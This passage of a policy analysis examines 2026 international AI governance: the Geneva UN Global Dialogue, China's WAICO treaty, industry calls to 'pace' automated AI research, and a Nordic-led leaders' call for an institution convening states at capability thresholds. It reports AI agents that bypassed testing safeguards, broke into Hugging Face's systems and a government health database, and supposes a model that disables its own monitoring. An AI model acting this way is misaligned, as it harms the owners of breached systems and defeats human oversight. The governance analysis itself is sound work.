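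None of the five named a trigger or a body to judge whether it had been met. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, came closest to the form of a conditional agreement, because he would act if voluntary principles failed. But he did not explain how governments would recognise that failure, and it would lead to new rule-making, much as Mozambique had suggested to the Security Council in 2023. His example, military AI, is also outside the Dialogue's mandate.

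Bahrain was the only one of the five to mention a treaty explicitly, but its plan is at a very early stage and there is no draft yet. Bahrain and the Digital Cooperation Organization, a group of states with headquarters in Riyadh, are doing what Bahrain's minister called exploratory work for initiating a study. If this progresses, Bahrain might be a useful host for talks, as a Gulf state on good terms with Washington and Beijing.

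Austria's state secretary argued that the 27 EU members had quickly agreed on a charter of digital sovereignty, so the world could do the same. The comparison is weak because EU members already share a parliament, a court and a large body of law, and none of them had to give up a lead in frontier AI to sign the charter.

Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, came closest to addressing automated AI research when he said that AI systems must not regulate themselves or "determine their own growth path outside clear human authority". Like the Seoul ministers' wording in 2024, his rule would probably not cover research that a company has authorised.

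### Why most delegations put access first

Most speakers from developing countries spent their three minutes on computing power, electricity, skills and money. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, called AI "first and foremost a development issue". Uganda's minister said Africa has less than 1% of the world's computing power for AI. Costa Rica's minister said Latin America and the Caribbean, with more than 660 million people, had attracted 1% of global investment in AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, reported that 27% of working-age people in richer countries use AI, compared with 15% in poorer ones. He said the rate in richer countries would be more than double the rate in poorer ones within a year if the trend continued.

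Pakistan's minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, said that inclusion without investment was "an empty promise" and asked for shared computing power, open models and progress on the Global Fund. She also wanted countries that are new to AI to help write the rules. India's minister said poorer countries could not take a meaningful part in governance until the world closed the gaps in capacity. The founder of Lawyers Hub, an African legal organisation, said the average African participant had spent €2,500 on the trip to Geneva, while some other participants had spent €200.

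Many of these governments also see the dangers of AI differently. Maria Ressa told the delegates that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry dealing with errors like these will probably want better data in its own language before it wants a rule about training runs in California.

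Access to AI also suits the UN, because it was the recurring theme that fitted the UN's work on development and could lead to real commitments. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, found that human rights divided the delegations. The EU, Australia and Uruguay cited human rights law in their national or joint statements, while the Group of 77's statement did not mention human rights. The analysis also found very little in the statements about where states might act to keep AI development from endangering peace or security.

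### Would limits lock in today's leaders?

Many supporters of access worry that limits on AI development would favour the countries already ahead. No government said exactly this in the plenary sessions, but Malawi and Indonesia came close. Malawi's minister said his country had to meet the same high standards as richer countries without their scale, which left it to choose between unacceptable risks and being left behind. Indonesia's Meutya Hafid summed up her government's position as "capacity before compliance".

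The full argument would be roughly that security checks, audits and safety cases cost a small laboratory nearly as much as a large one, so strict rules burden newcomers most. A pause would then leave American and Chinese companies with the best models while everyone else promised not to build anything better. Poorer countries would have to rent those models on whatever terms the owners set. Zambia, speaking for a group of states that works on AI capacity with China's support, said every country has an equal right to design and develop AI as well as to use it. A treaty that preserved the present order would be hard to reconcile with that right.

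Tallinn answered that people confuse two frontiers: the race among a few companies to make AI more capable, where most of the danger lies, and the work of doctors, farmers and businesses learning to use existing AI, where most of the benefit lies. He said limits on the first need not slow the second. He added that countries with no say over frontier AI are exposed to its risks anyway, so closing the AI divide and governing the risks are a single agenda. Kenya's minister had similarly complained the day before about countries bearing harms they did not create.

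This is a good answer for Malawi, which wants to use AI and is far from training a frontier model. A treaty with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would barely restrict it. While the leading countries paused, others could keep developing models below the limit, so the gap would shrink. That is one reason an American government might object to a pause, and the two complaints cannot both be entirely right about the same treaty.

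The answer is less convincing for countries that hope to build frontier models themselves. Saudi Arabia told the Dialogue that it aims for 6 gigawatts of computing capacity within a few years. A pause would let it catch up with the leading countries but not overtake them. Tallinn's distinction between two frontiers also holds only if the companies release their models and their governments let foreigners use them, and he acknowledged that companies and governments both control access. Strickland offered American technology through partnerships and China's minister offered open models, but either country could withdraw its offer.

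Supporters of a treaty could address this worry by making access an obligation under it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons, but many of those states think the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain, especially on disarmament. Delegates who remember this will want the computing power and money early, and certainly before any trigger is met.

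Tallinn also gave the clearest account of automated AI research in the closing plenary. He said the leading companies now openly pursue recursive self-improvement, and that letting machines do this research autonomously risks losing control of them. Company leaders say they would like to slow down but cannot because of commercial and geopolitical pressure, so he wanted the UN to help build international pressure for a safe pace. He did not suggest what finding should slow the companies, or by how much. When the moderator asked each panellist for a word to carry to the next Dialogue, Tallinn chose "urgency" and Namibia's minister, Emma Theofelus, chose "equity".

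### What the co-chairs recorded

López and Tammsaar found four areas of emerging convergence, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
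3. Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring different approaches together.

Access and capacity are recurring themes in the first two areas. None of the four areas mentions thresholds, red lines, pauses, verification, loss of control or automated AI research. The word "risks" appears once, without an example, and the only specific harms are to children. All four parts of a conditional treaty are missing, so the grade for these conclusions is "ignored".

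Tammsaar had said at the close that the summary must reflect both the convergence and the diversity of views. As a list of agreed points, it leaves out disputes and attributes no position to any government. The closest it comes to showing disagreement is its call for "interoperable approaches", meaning national rules that differ but can work together. Both Austria and the United States could accept that phrase, Austria as a step towards a binding framework and the United States as a reason not to have one.

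The omissions are more striking given the safety group's report to the closing plenary, in which its co-chairs, including Costa Rica's minister, Paula Bogantes, asked for shared methods for evaluating models, independent testing and a way for countries to report incidents to each other. Cambodia had also asked for cooperation on incidents, and for governments to exchange information about emerging AI capabilities. A trigger based on test results or accidents would depend on this kind of work. This may be the easiest place for supporters of a treaty to start, because it requires no agreement about pauses and doesn't threaten anyone's right to develop AI.

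Campaigners had asked for much firmer language. The *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, from the civil society digital policy project CADE, describes a request for the summary to include prohibitions on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, the use of AI for lethal force, and AI that adds to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None of the five appears among the areas of convergence. The last would have mattered most for a treaty on frontier models, because it covers a capability similar to one that the Seoul ministers singled out in 2024. The other four concern how people use AI, and none of the five deals with a model that escapes its developer's control.

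Speakers from civil society made related demands in the hall. The Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of digital rights groups, told governments not to fear red lines, by which it meant mainly privacy and the environment. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, wanted global minimum standards that made clear what is and is not acceptable. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Global Network Initiative credited the organisers with asking participants how the Dialogue should work, but considered it unclear how far they would use the suggestions. The co-chairs, two ambassadors with small teams, had received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting and could never have reflected them all.

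The Co-Chairs' summary also records calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. By that measure, developing countries did well in Geneva, because their main concern is now on record as common ground and anyone who drafts a treaty will have to address it.

### When governments can change the mandate

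The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. They have a harder job than López and Tammsaar because they must also lead governments in negotiating "common understandings" on AI governance. A single determined government may be able to keep thresholds out of that text, which it could not do with the Geneva summary, but anything governments agree on will carry more weight than that summary. South Korea hosted the 2024 summit at which ministers planned to work on thresholds, so Cha could cite that as a precedent if he wanted to revive the subject. The Panel's first full report should be available before the Dialogue meets.

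Switzerland will host the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley. It opens in Geneva on 21 June 2027, about seven weeks after that year's Dialogue. The General Assembly can pass a new resolution whenever enough members want one, but its first scheduled chance to reconsider the Dialogue's mandate is its review of the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027.

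## China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Global Dialogue closed in Geneva, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Dialogue had ended with a summary that no government approved. WAICO is based on a treaty, which the UN's advisory body had said in 2024 any strong AI agency would need. China and its partners went from a proposal to a signed text in under a year, probably because the text requires very little of its members.

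### From proposal to signature

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presented it as part of a Chinese effort to make AI development and governance more open and equitable. Li suggested Shanghai as the headquarters. The conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day.

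Xi Jinping took up the proposal on 1 November 2025 at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), Xi hoped that members would cooperate on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards. Governance rules could include limits on dangerous models, but Xi did not specify any. He wanted AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", and China's Foreign Ministry later used the same adjectives to describe the founding agreement's aims.

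No government formally announced that it would join until the signing, as TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) pointed out. Caixin Global, in an AI-generated summary of its own reporting, traces the faster pace to an event at UN headquarters where China and Zambia promoted help for countries building their AI skills.

Xi opened the 2026 conference the day after the signing. He said that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", not a solo performance by one country, and he called WAICO a response to the Global South (developing countries). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported his promise that laws, application standards and ethical guidelines would keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". The published accounts of the speech don't mention anything like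 the pause button that China's ambassador had raised in 2023, or any plan for what to do if AI stopped being controllable.

Most of his specific promises concerned access. China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, work with regional groups such as the African Union to open centres for applying AI, and bring its "Mazu" weather-warning system to 30 countries. The training offer is small. If the places were split evenly among WAICO's other members alone, each would get about 27 a year.

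### What the members signed

The agreement covers purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership, according to *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report by Sun and Zhou (2026) for the state news agency. The terms in the table come from that report and three other accounts: *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs; *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing by SESEC, a European standards project in China; and *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states.

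| Subject | Terms of the agreement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To promote cooperation on AI and its global governance, and to keep development healthy, orderly, safe and fair |
| Principles | The UN Charter, respect for national sovereignty, a "people-centered" approach |
| Functions | To harmonise technical standards, help different systems work together and support open-source AI |
| Organs | A Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out |
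| Further bodies | The Council can create subsidiary bodies and working groups |
| Membership | Open to any state |
| Observers | The Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations |

None of the four accounts mentions a capability threshold, an emergency meeting, model testing, verification between members, a limit on development or automated AI research. The accounts describe none of the four parts of a conditional treaty, so on this evidence the agreement's grade is "ignored".

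They also leave out how the Council votes and how many states must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. If decisions require consensus, Russia, which opposes supranational oversight of AI, could block any limits a member proposed. Majority voting would let a large group of countries without frontier companies try to restrict China's, and China probably would not found an organisation that could do that against its will.

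Sun and Zhou assured countries thinking of joining that membership would not affect their cooperation with others or bring "unnecessary" constraints or limits on their AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for limits that members consider necessary. But the assurance is meant to attract members, and a government that joined because of it could fairly complain if the Council later tried to stop a training run.

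The same report gives three priorities for the organisation's work:

1. Building up AI skills and access in developing countries, through training, joint research and exchanges on policy.
2. Matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encouraging open-source projects.
3. Supporting the UN, including the Global Digital Compact and its development goals.

The second priority concerns trade more than arms control. Chinese companies would be the obvious suppliers, since China is the only member whose companies build models near the frontier. The third priority could bring WAICO into contact with the UN's Panel and Global Dialogue, though neither can set limits.

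China was the first member to ratify. The NPC Standing Committee approved the agreement on 6 November 2026 (*全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Cao and Sun (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that three days later a Foreign Ministry spokesman was still talking about preparations and getting the organisation running. He said it would concentrate on practical cooperation and skills for the Global South. WAICO was therefore probably not yet in full operation, and nobody could judge it by its decisions.

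### Who joined and who stayed out

Eight more states signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The number of signatories had reached 38 by mid-August and was the same when China ratified in November.

SESEC places 16 of the first 37 members in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The larger members include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and South Africa. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 cover nearly half of the world's land and population. China and Russia account for much of that, though.

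The list does not include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India, Saudi Arabia or any member of the European Union. Thailand is not on it either, although its prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference, mostly about using AI against online fraud.

Several members had already told the UN what they wanted, and their priorities differed. Indonesia had put capacity first and Pakistan investment, while Cambodia wanted cooperation on AI incidents and Mozambique had raised the idea of a treaty on existential risk. A member that wanted to discuss limits on AI could therefore find some support, though the group's common interest is access to AI.

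In Shanghai, the Cambodian prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results such as wider access to advanced models and computing power. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan offered to host a regional office for Central Asia. According to Caixin Global, he also said that governance had to cover the whole supply chain, from semiconductors to ethics. He did not propose tracking semiconductors, which most treaty designs depend on.

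### What China's own documents say about losing control

Chinese officials have written in some detail elsewhere about loss of control of AI, so ignorance of the danger does not explain why WAICO says nothing about limits.

Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and China (2025) included its text in a submission to a UN commission on science and technology. The initiative describes the risks of AI as hard to foresee and gives development and security equal weight. Under the initiative, developers should ensure that AI always remains under human control, and governments should test systems according to their level of risk. It also supports discussing an international institution to govern AI within the UN framework. WAICO is outside the UN system, so it departs in that respect from the initiative it is supposed to carry out.

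A year later, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) used similar language, supporting AI development while ensuring "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". Xi's 2026 speech repeated three of those four ideas. Chinese officials also call technology "controllable" when it does not depend on foreign suppliers, so the word's appearance in a speech is weak evidence of concern about runaway AI.

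The Global AI Governance Action Plan, published with Li's proposal in July 2025, opens by calling AI a potential "international public good" that brings unprecedented opportunities and risks (translation of Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Most of its thirteen points are about innovation, infrastructure, data and helping poorer countries. The point on safety, which is more useful to a treaty designer, recommends prompt risk assessment, a system for testing AI, different rules for different levels of risk, and sharing information about threats along with an emergency response. These measures could help form a treaty's trigger and warning system. But the plan sets no level of risk at which states must act, and it does not propose that anyone stop developing a model.

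China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national cybersecurity standards committee released in September 2025, goes much further in describing the danger. It warns that an AI system could make an unexpected leap in intelligence and might then acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. One of its principles is to prevent loss of control that could threaten human survival. It recommends that people keep the final decision at critical points and have ways to cut a system off in an extreme situation. It also grades risk partly by how capable a system is, which is the closest Chinese counterpart to a capability threshold.

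Many researchers fear that automated AI research could cause a sudden leap in intelligence, but the framework does not make such research a trigger. The framework is also only technical guidance for China. It has no legal force, and other states have no part in it. If a Chinese laboratory found that its model could evade monitoring, the framework would give officials good reason to intervene, but it would not require them to tell anyone abroad.

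China's language on loss of control is thus frankest in a domestic document and mildest in an agreement with other states. A simple explanation is that countries such as Laos and Lesotho are not about to lose control of a frontier model and came to Shanghai to discuss other matters. A less charitable one is that China wants to decide for itself how to respond to the danger. In a position paper of 23 July 2026, a week after the signing, China argued that every country has the right to choose its own path of technological development, a right that would be hard to reconcile with a foreign finding that a Chinese training run must stop.

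### What Guterres said in Shanghai

António Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

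Guterres's presence gave WAICO, a body outside the UN, some of the UN's approval. His attendance was unsurprising, because WAICO promises to support the Global Digital Compact, and he has spent years asking for the kind of help for developing countries that Xi was offering. In his speech, he announced that the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development, praised China's open-source models, and asked for affordable computing power.

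In brief remarks on rules, he said he wanted countries to recognise each other's governance standards, including those for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability, with international law as the basis. Mutual recognition would help a conditional treaty, under which American and Chinese institutes would have to accept each other's verdicts. Guterres had asked for much the same in Geneva, but he did not say in either city what should happen to a model that failed testing.

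Giving every nation a seat is hard to combine with a conditional treaty, because Barten's proposal needs the United States and China before anyone else, and two governments will negotiate faster than 193. Even if those two wrote the first draft, a treaty could give other countries a say by letting them join the body that reviews test results.

### Washington's unsent letter

The United States reacted indirectly, through a State Department draft letter to the 35 countries that had signed its AI Opportunity Statement in June. The draft warned them against "duplicative initiatives" and said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported in August that the letter was undated, still unsent, and named neither China nor WAICO, though the article left little doubt about the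 target.

The letter was meant to protect Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Seven countries, including the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, founded it in December 2025, and 25 had signed its declaration by August. None of the founders appears on SESEC's list of WAICO members. ChinaTechNews describes the letter as an attempt to stop countries from belonging to both groups.

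As reported, the draft objects to divided loyalty but does not address whether WAICO would make AI safer or more dangerous. The rivalry is still bad for a conditional treaty, which needs both Washington and Beijing. If governments come to see any AI forum as a choice between the two, the treaty will have trouble finding a neutral host, and Kazakhstan or Indonesia may hesitate to support a Chinese proposal on safety for fear of losing American chips. TNW reported that the two governments were at least preparing for their first official talks on AI under Trump, so the rivalry had not ended all contact between them.

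Most European governments have distanced themselves from WAICO mainly by not joining. SESEC lists three European members: Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. SESEC works for European standards bodies and does not speak for any government, but its briefing suggests what may worry Europeans. In it, SESEC calls WAICO's scale considerable and asks whether its open structure will lead to real pluralism or to "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". This concern is as much commercial as political, because a country that adopts Chinese technical standards will find Chinese products easier to buy.

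### A development club or a place for later limits?

WAICO can be read as a body for development and influence that does not address limits on AI. Its priorities, its members' requests and Xi's promises all fit this reading. Analysts quoted by TNW see it as an organisation for developing countries outside Western frameworks, and an Asian diplomat said that China "portrays itself as speaking up" for countries left behind. Kynge (2026) writes in *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, for the London think tank Chatham House, that China wants to set the rules for AI use as its models catch up with American ones. Rules for use are separate from rules about what a laboratory may build.

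China also has a commercial reason to avoid limits. Alibaba's open Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, according to Hugging Face figures cited by ChinaTechNews, while Google's Gemma had 418 million and Meta's Llama 227 million across 2026. Downloads are a rough measure, since one developer can make thousands, but the lead is large. These free models probably improve China's standing more than any treaty could. A rule requiring companies to prove a model safe before releasing its weights would delay the models China is offering its partners.

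The more hopeful view is that members could add limits later. The agreement already lists safety among its aims. The Council can create working groups, and as far as the official accounts show, this does not require amending the treaty. Harmonising technical standards could extend to standards for testing dangerous abilities. The Council can also admit observers, so American officials could in theory attend without the United States joining. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, argued in November that governance lags far behind the technology and cannot wait. But it praised China's quick ratification as the remedy and did not call for a pause.

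The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency gives this view some support. The agency began in 1957 with a mission to spread peaceful nuclear technology, and its role in policing that technology grew substantially after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 led to far more extensive inspections. But the IAEA's statute provided for safeguards from the start, and both the United States and the Soviet Union were members. The official accounts of WAICO mention no safeguards, and the United States, one of the two countries that matter most, is not a member.

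The absence of the United States is the main obstacle. If the Council agreed that members must stop training any model that could disable its own monitoring, the rule would apply to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot but not to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. China would be committing to halt its own companies while American ones continued, which no Chinese government is likely to accept. A pause on frontier AI therefore cannot originate in WAICO, whatever its agreement allows.

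WAICO could still help spread a conditional treaty. If the United States and China agreed on a trigger between themselves, they would need other countries' help to keep companies from moving their training runs abroad. Malaysia, a founding member of WAICO, already hosts large data centres that foreign companies use. China could ask members to report big clusters of chips and offer training and computing power in return, which would give developing countries the early benefits they wanted in Geneva.

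For now, the first view fits the evidence much better. The Council's first working groups will show more clearly than any speech which view is right. A group on reporting serious AI incidents would be a small step towards limits that members such as Cambodia have already said they want, and China would give up very little by proposing one.

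## September 2026: leaders ask for a body that convenes states at capability thresholds

On 21 September 2026, as governments gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway published a one-page appeal about frontier AI. The leaders who signed it asked UN members to explore creating an institution that would, among other things, bring states together when AI models reach certain levels of capability. The appeal appears to be the first text from a group of national leaders to attach any international consequence, in this case a meeting of states, to a capability threshold.

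### A summer of incidents

By September governments could discuss actual cases of AI systems escaping control, as well as forecasts. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his company. On 23 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He had signed the leaders' call two days before.

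In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Pacing means slowing development without stopping it.

Amodei took up the word on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building the next generation. He thought companies should pursue this recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". His other reason for pacing the frontier was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

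In 2023, he wrote, a pause would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers spent the time on safety. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same continuing access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
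2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking the problem of verification seriously.

### How long could the companies slow down?

Amodei wants companies to slow down now, so his outline does not name a test result or incident that would trigger the slowdown. It also does not say what would let companies speed up again. The closest he comes to a condition is that companies should take "adequate time" to make each model safe, and outside evaluators should confirm that they have. Much would depend on what happens when the evaluators do not confirm it.

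He warned that if democracies slow by more than their companies' lead over China, Chinese projects "will pull ahead" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If that lead were nine months, for example, American companies could slow by at most nine months, which is less than the extra year or two he hopes for. Unless the lead is longer than the time he needs, China has to slow down as well. His third step may therefore matter most, and he acknowledged that Chinese cooperation would be hard to get.

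In November he published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He added in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is a condition for a halt, but Anthropic alone would decide when the evidence was good enough.

One of the five principles he suggested for legislation is more useful to a treaty designer. He wants "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", which would legally limit automated AI research itself. To use this as a trigger, governments would need to agree on how to measure the speed and what happens at the limit. They could start with the company figures on how much research AI does without people.

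### The other companies reply

Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the September essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz. They agreed more on the direction than the details. Altman said progress would still be rapid, but "slower than it otherwise could be".

OpenAI had come closer than Amodei to a conditional approach a few days earlier. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, promised to advocate international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". Lehane also wanted shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, but he listed them as part of a national framework and did not link them to a halt. A government that combined the two ideas would have the beginnings of a treaty, with a measurable trigger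 and a consequence.

Hassabis had proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would probably need industry money to hire good people and pay for large-scale tests. Musk wanted competitors to have a week or two to examine each other's new models, because he doubted that officials understood the technology well enough. Rivals would look hard for faults but would also have a reason to exaggerate them. A treaty could therefore use their findings as evidence but could hardly let rivals decide when to stop development.

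Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that every laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and faces significant liability if it does not. His argument has the same weakness as that of the Panel's critics, since no company could pay for the damage from a large enough disaster. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said market forces were enough and "we don't need any new laws". His opposition is unsurprising, since a limit on training would make Nvidia's chips less valuable.

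David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their campaign was a bid for "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets rules written to suit itself. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but said that a handful of entities must not control it. Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company loses less from a slowdown that applies to everyone. That is a good reason for somebody else to set the pace, even if Amodei is right about the danger.

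### The leaders' call, point by point

The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, organised the governments' reply. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) begins with AI's potential to improve lives, then describes AI systems that bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. It names no company, but the description closely fits the attack on Hugging Face. The leaders say AI must stay under human control and welcome "recently launched initiatives", possibly including Amodei's, to manage the risks, but they do not ask anyone to slow down.

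The leaders first ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They also say evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks. This is an odd request to make of companies, since only a government can make testing mandatory for all of them, and the leaders do not promise to pass such a law.

"Pre-deployment" is also too late for some dangers. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face, so a company could comply fully with a rule about testing before release and still have the same accident. Any rule tied to release could also miss automated AI research inside the company.

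The leaders' second, more practical request is for governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. Most of this could begin without a new institution. It also addresses the complaints about access that dominated the Global Dialogue in Geneva, though expertise in evaluation may not satisfy countries that asked for computing power.

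Only the third request includes an element of a conditional treaty. It asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The table applies the four-part test to this proposal.

| Part of a conditional treaty | What the leaders ask for | What they leave open |
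|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Capability thresholds" | Which abilities count, at what level, and who sets the levels |
| Judge | Nobody named | Whether companies, national institutes, the UN Panel or the new institution would decide that a model has crossed a threshold |
| Consequence | States meet | How soon, with what powers, and whether development continues in the meantime |
| Verification | An institution able to "enable verification" | What it would verify, since the call sets no limits, and whether it could inspect anything |

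The leaders' call is graded "borrowed in part", and it fits that grade more clearly than the Seoul ministers' 2024 statement did. The Seoul ministers planned to identify thresholds but did not say what states would do when a model reached one. The leaders asked for a body that would convene states at that point, but they did not propose a pause, and nothing in their text would lead to one automatically.

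Suppose the institution exists and the American government's testers find that an unreleased model can disable the software monitoring it. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require the government to halt the training run if the testers judged the risk unacceptable. Under the leaders' call, the institution would invite governments to a meeting if someone told it about the finding, but the company could continue training before, during and after that meeting.

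Such a meeting would still let governments learn about a dangerous model at roughly the same time, and a president who had to explain to other leaders why a company was carrying on would have a reason to stop the company. The institution would also already have standards and staff, whereas negotiations under Mozambique's 2023 proposal or the UN advisory body's 2024 proposal would have started with much less in place.

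William MacAskill's plan for a convention on automated AI research also ends in a meeting, but the United States would pause frontier development for a month while it took place. Adding a similar pause would probably improve the leaders' text more than any other change. If states agreed in advance to stop the relevant training for thirty days whenever the institution convened them, crossing the threshold would have a real consequence, and the model under discussion would not improve during the talks. States would still need someone to judge whether the threshold had been crossed.

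The call does not mention automated AI research, although Amodei had put it first among his concerns nine days earlier. The institution could choose it as one of the thresholds, but the text does not require it to.

### Who signed, and who did not

Finland counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The numbers differ because Finland has two signatories, Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc reported 21 countries and the Commission. Either another country had joined the call, which remained open, or someone had subtracted only von der Leyen from the 22 names and so counted Finland twice.

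Most of the signatories are presidents or prime ministers, including those of Germany, Canada, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers.

The launch list included none of the five permanent members of the Security Council, nor India, Japan, South Korea or Brazil. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because no institution can give much warning about frontier models if the countries that build them do not take part. The absence of Britain and France is more surprising. Britain started the series of AI safety summits. France convened the Security Council to discuss the same danger two days after the launch, and in November it issued its own appeal, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

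The signatories have some influence over the supply of computing power. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United Arab Emirates is building very large data centres. Verification would be easier if both countries took part. The signatories also differ in their political alignments. Kazakhstan and South Africa had joined China's WAICO that summer, and Bahrain had told the Geneva meeting that it was exploring a study of a global AI treaty. Governments that disagree about who should lead on AI can evidently still sign the same statement about thresholds, at least when it involves no major commitments.

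### Guterres and Trump address the General Assembly

The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 statements in that year's general debate mentioned AI, whereas five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. Days before the session opened, António Guterres had named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats".

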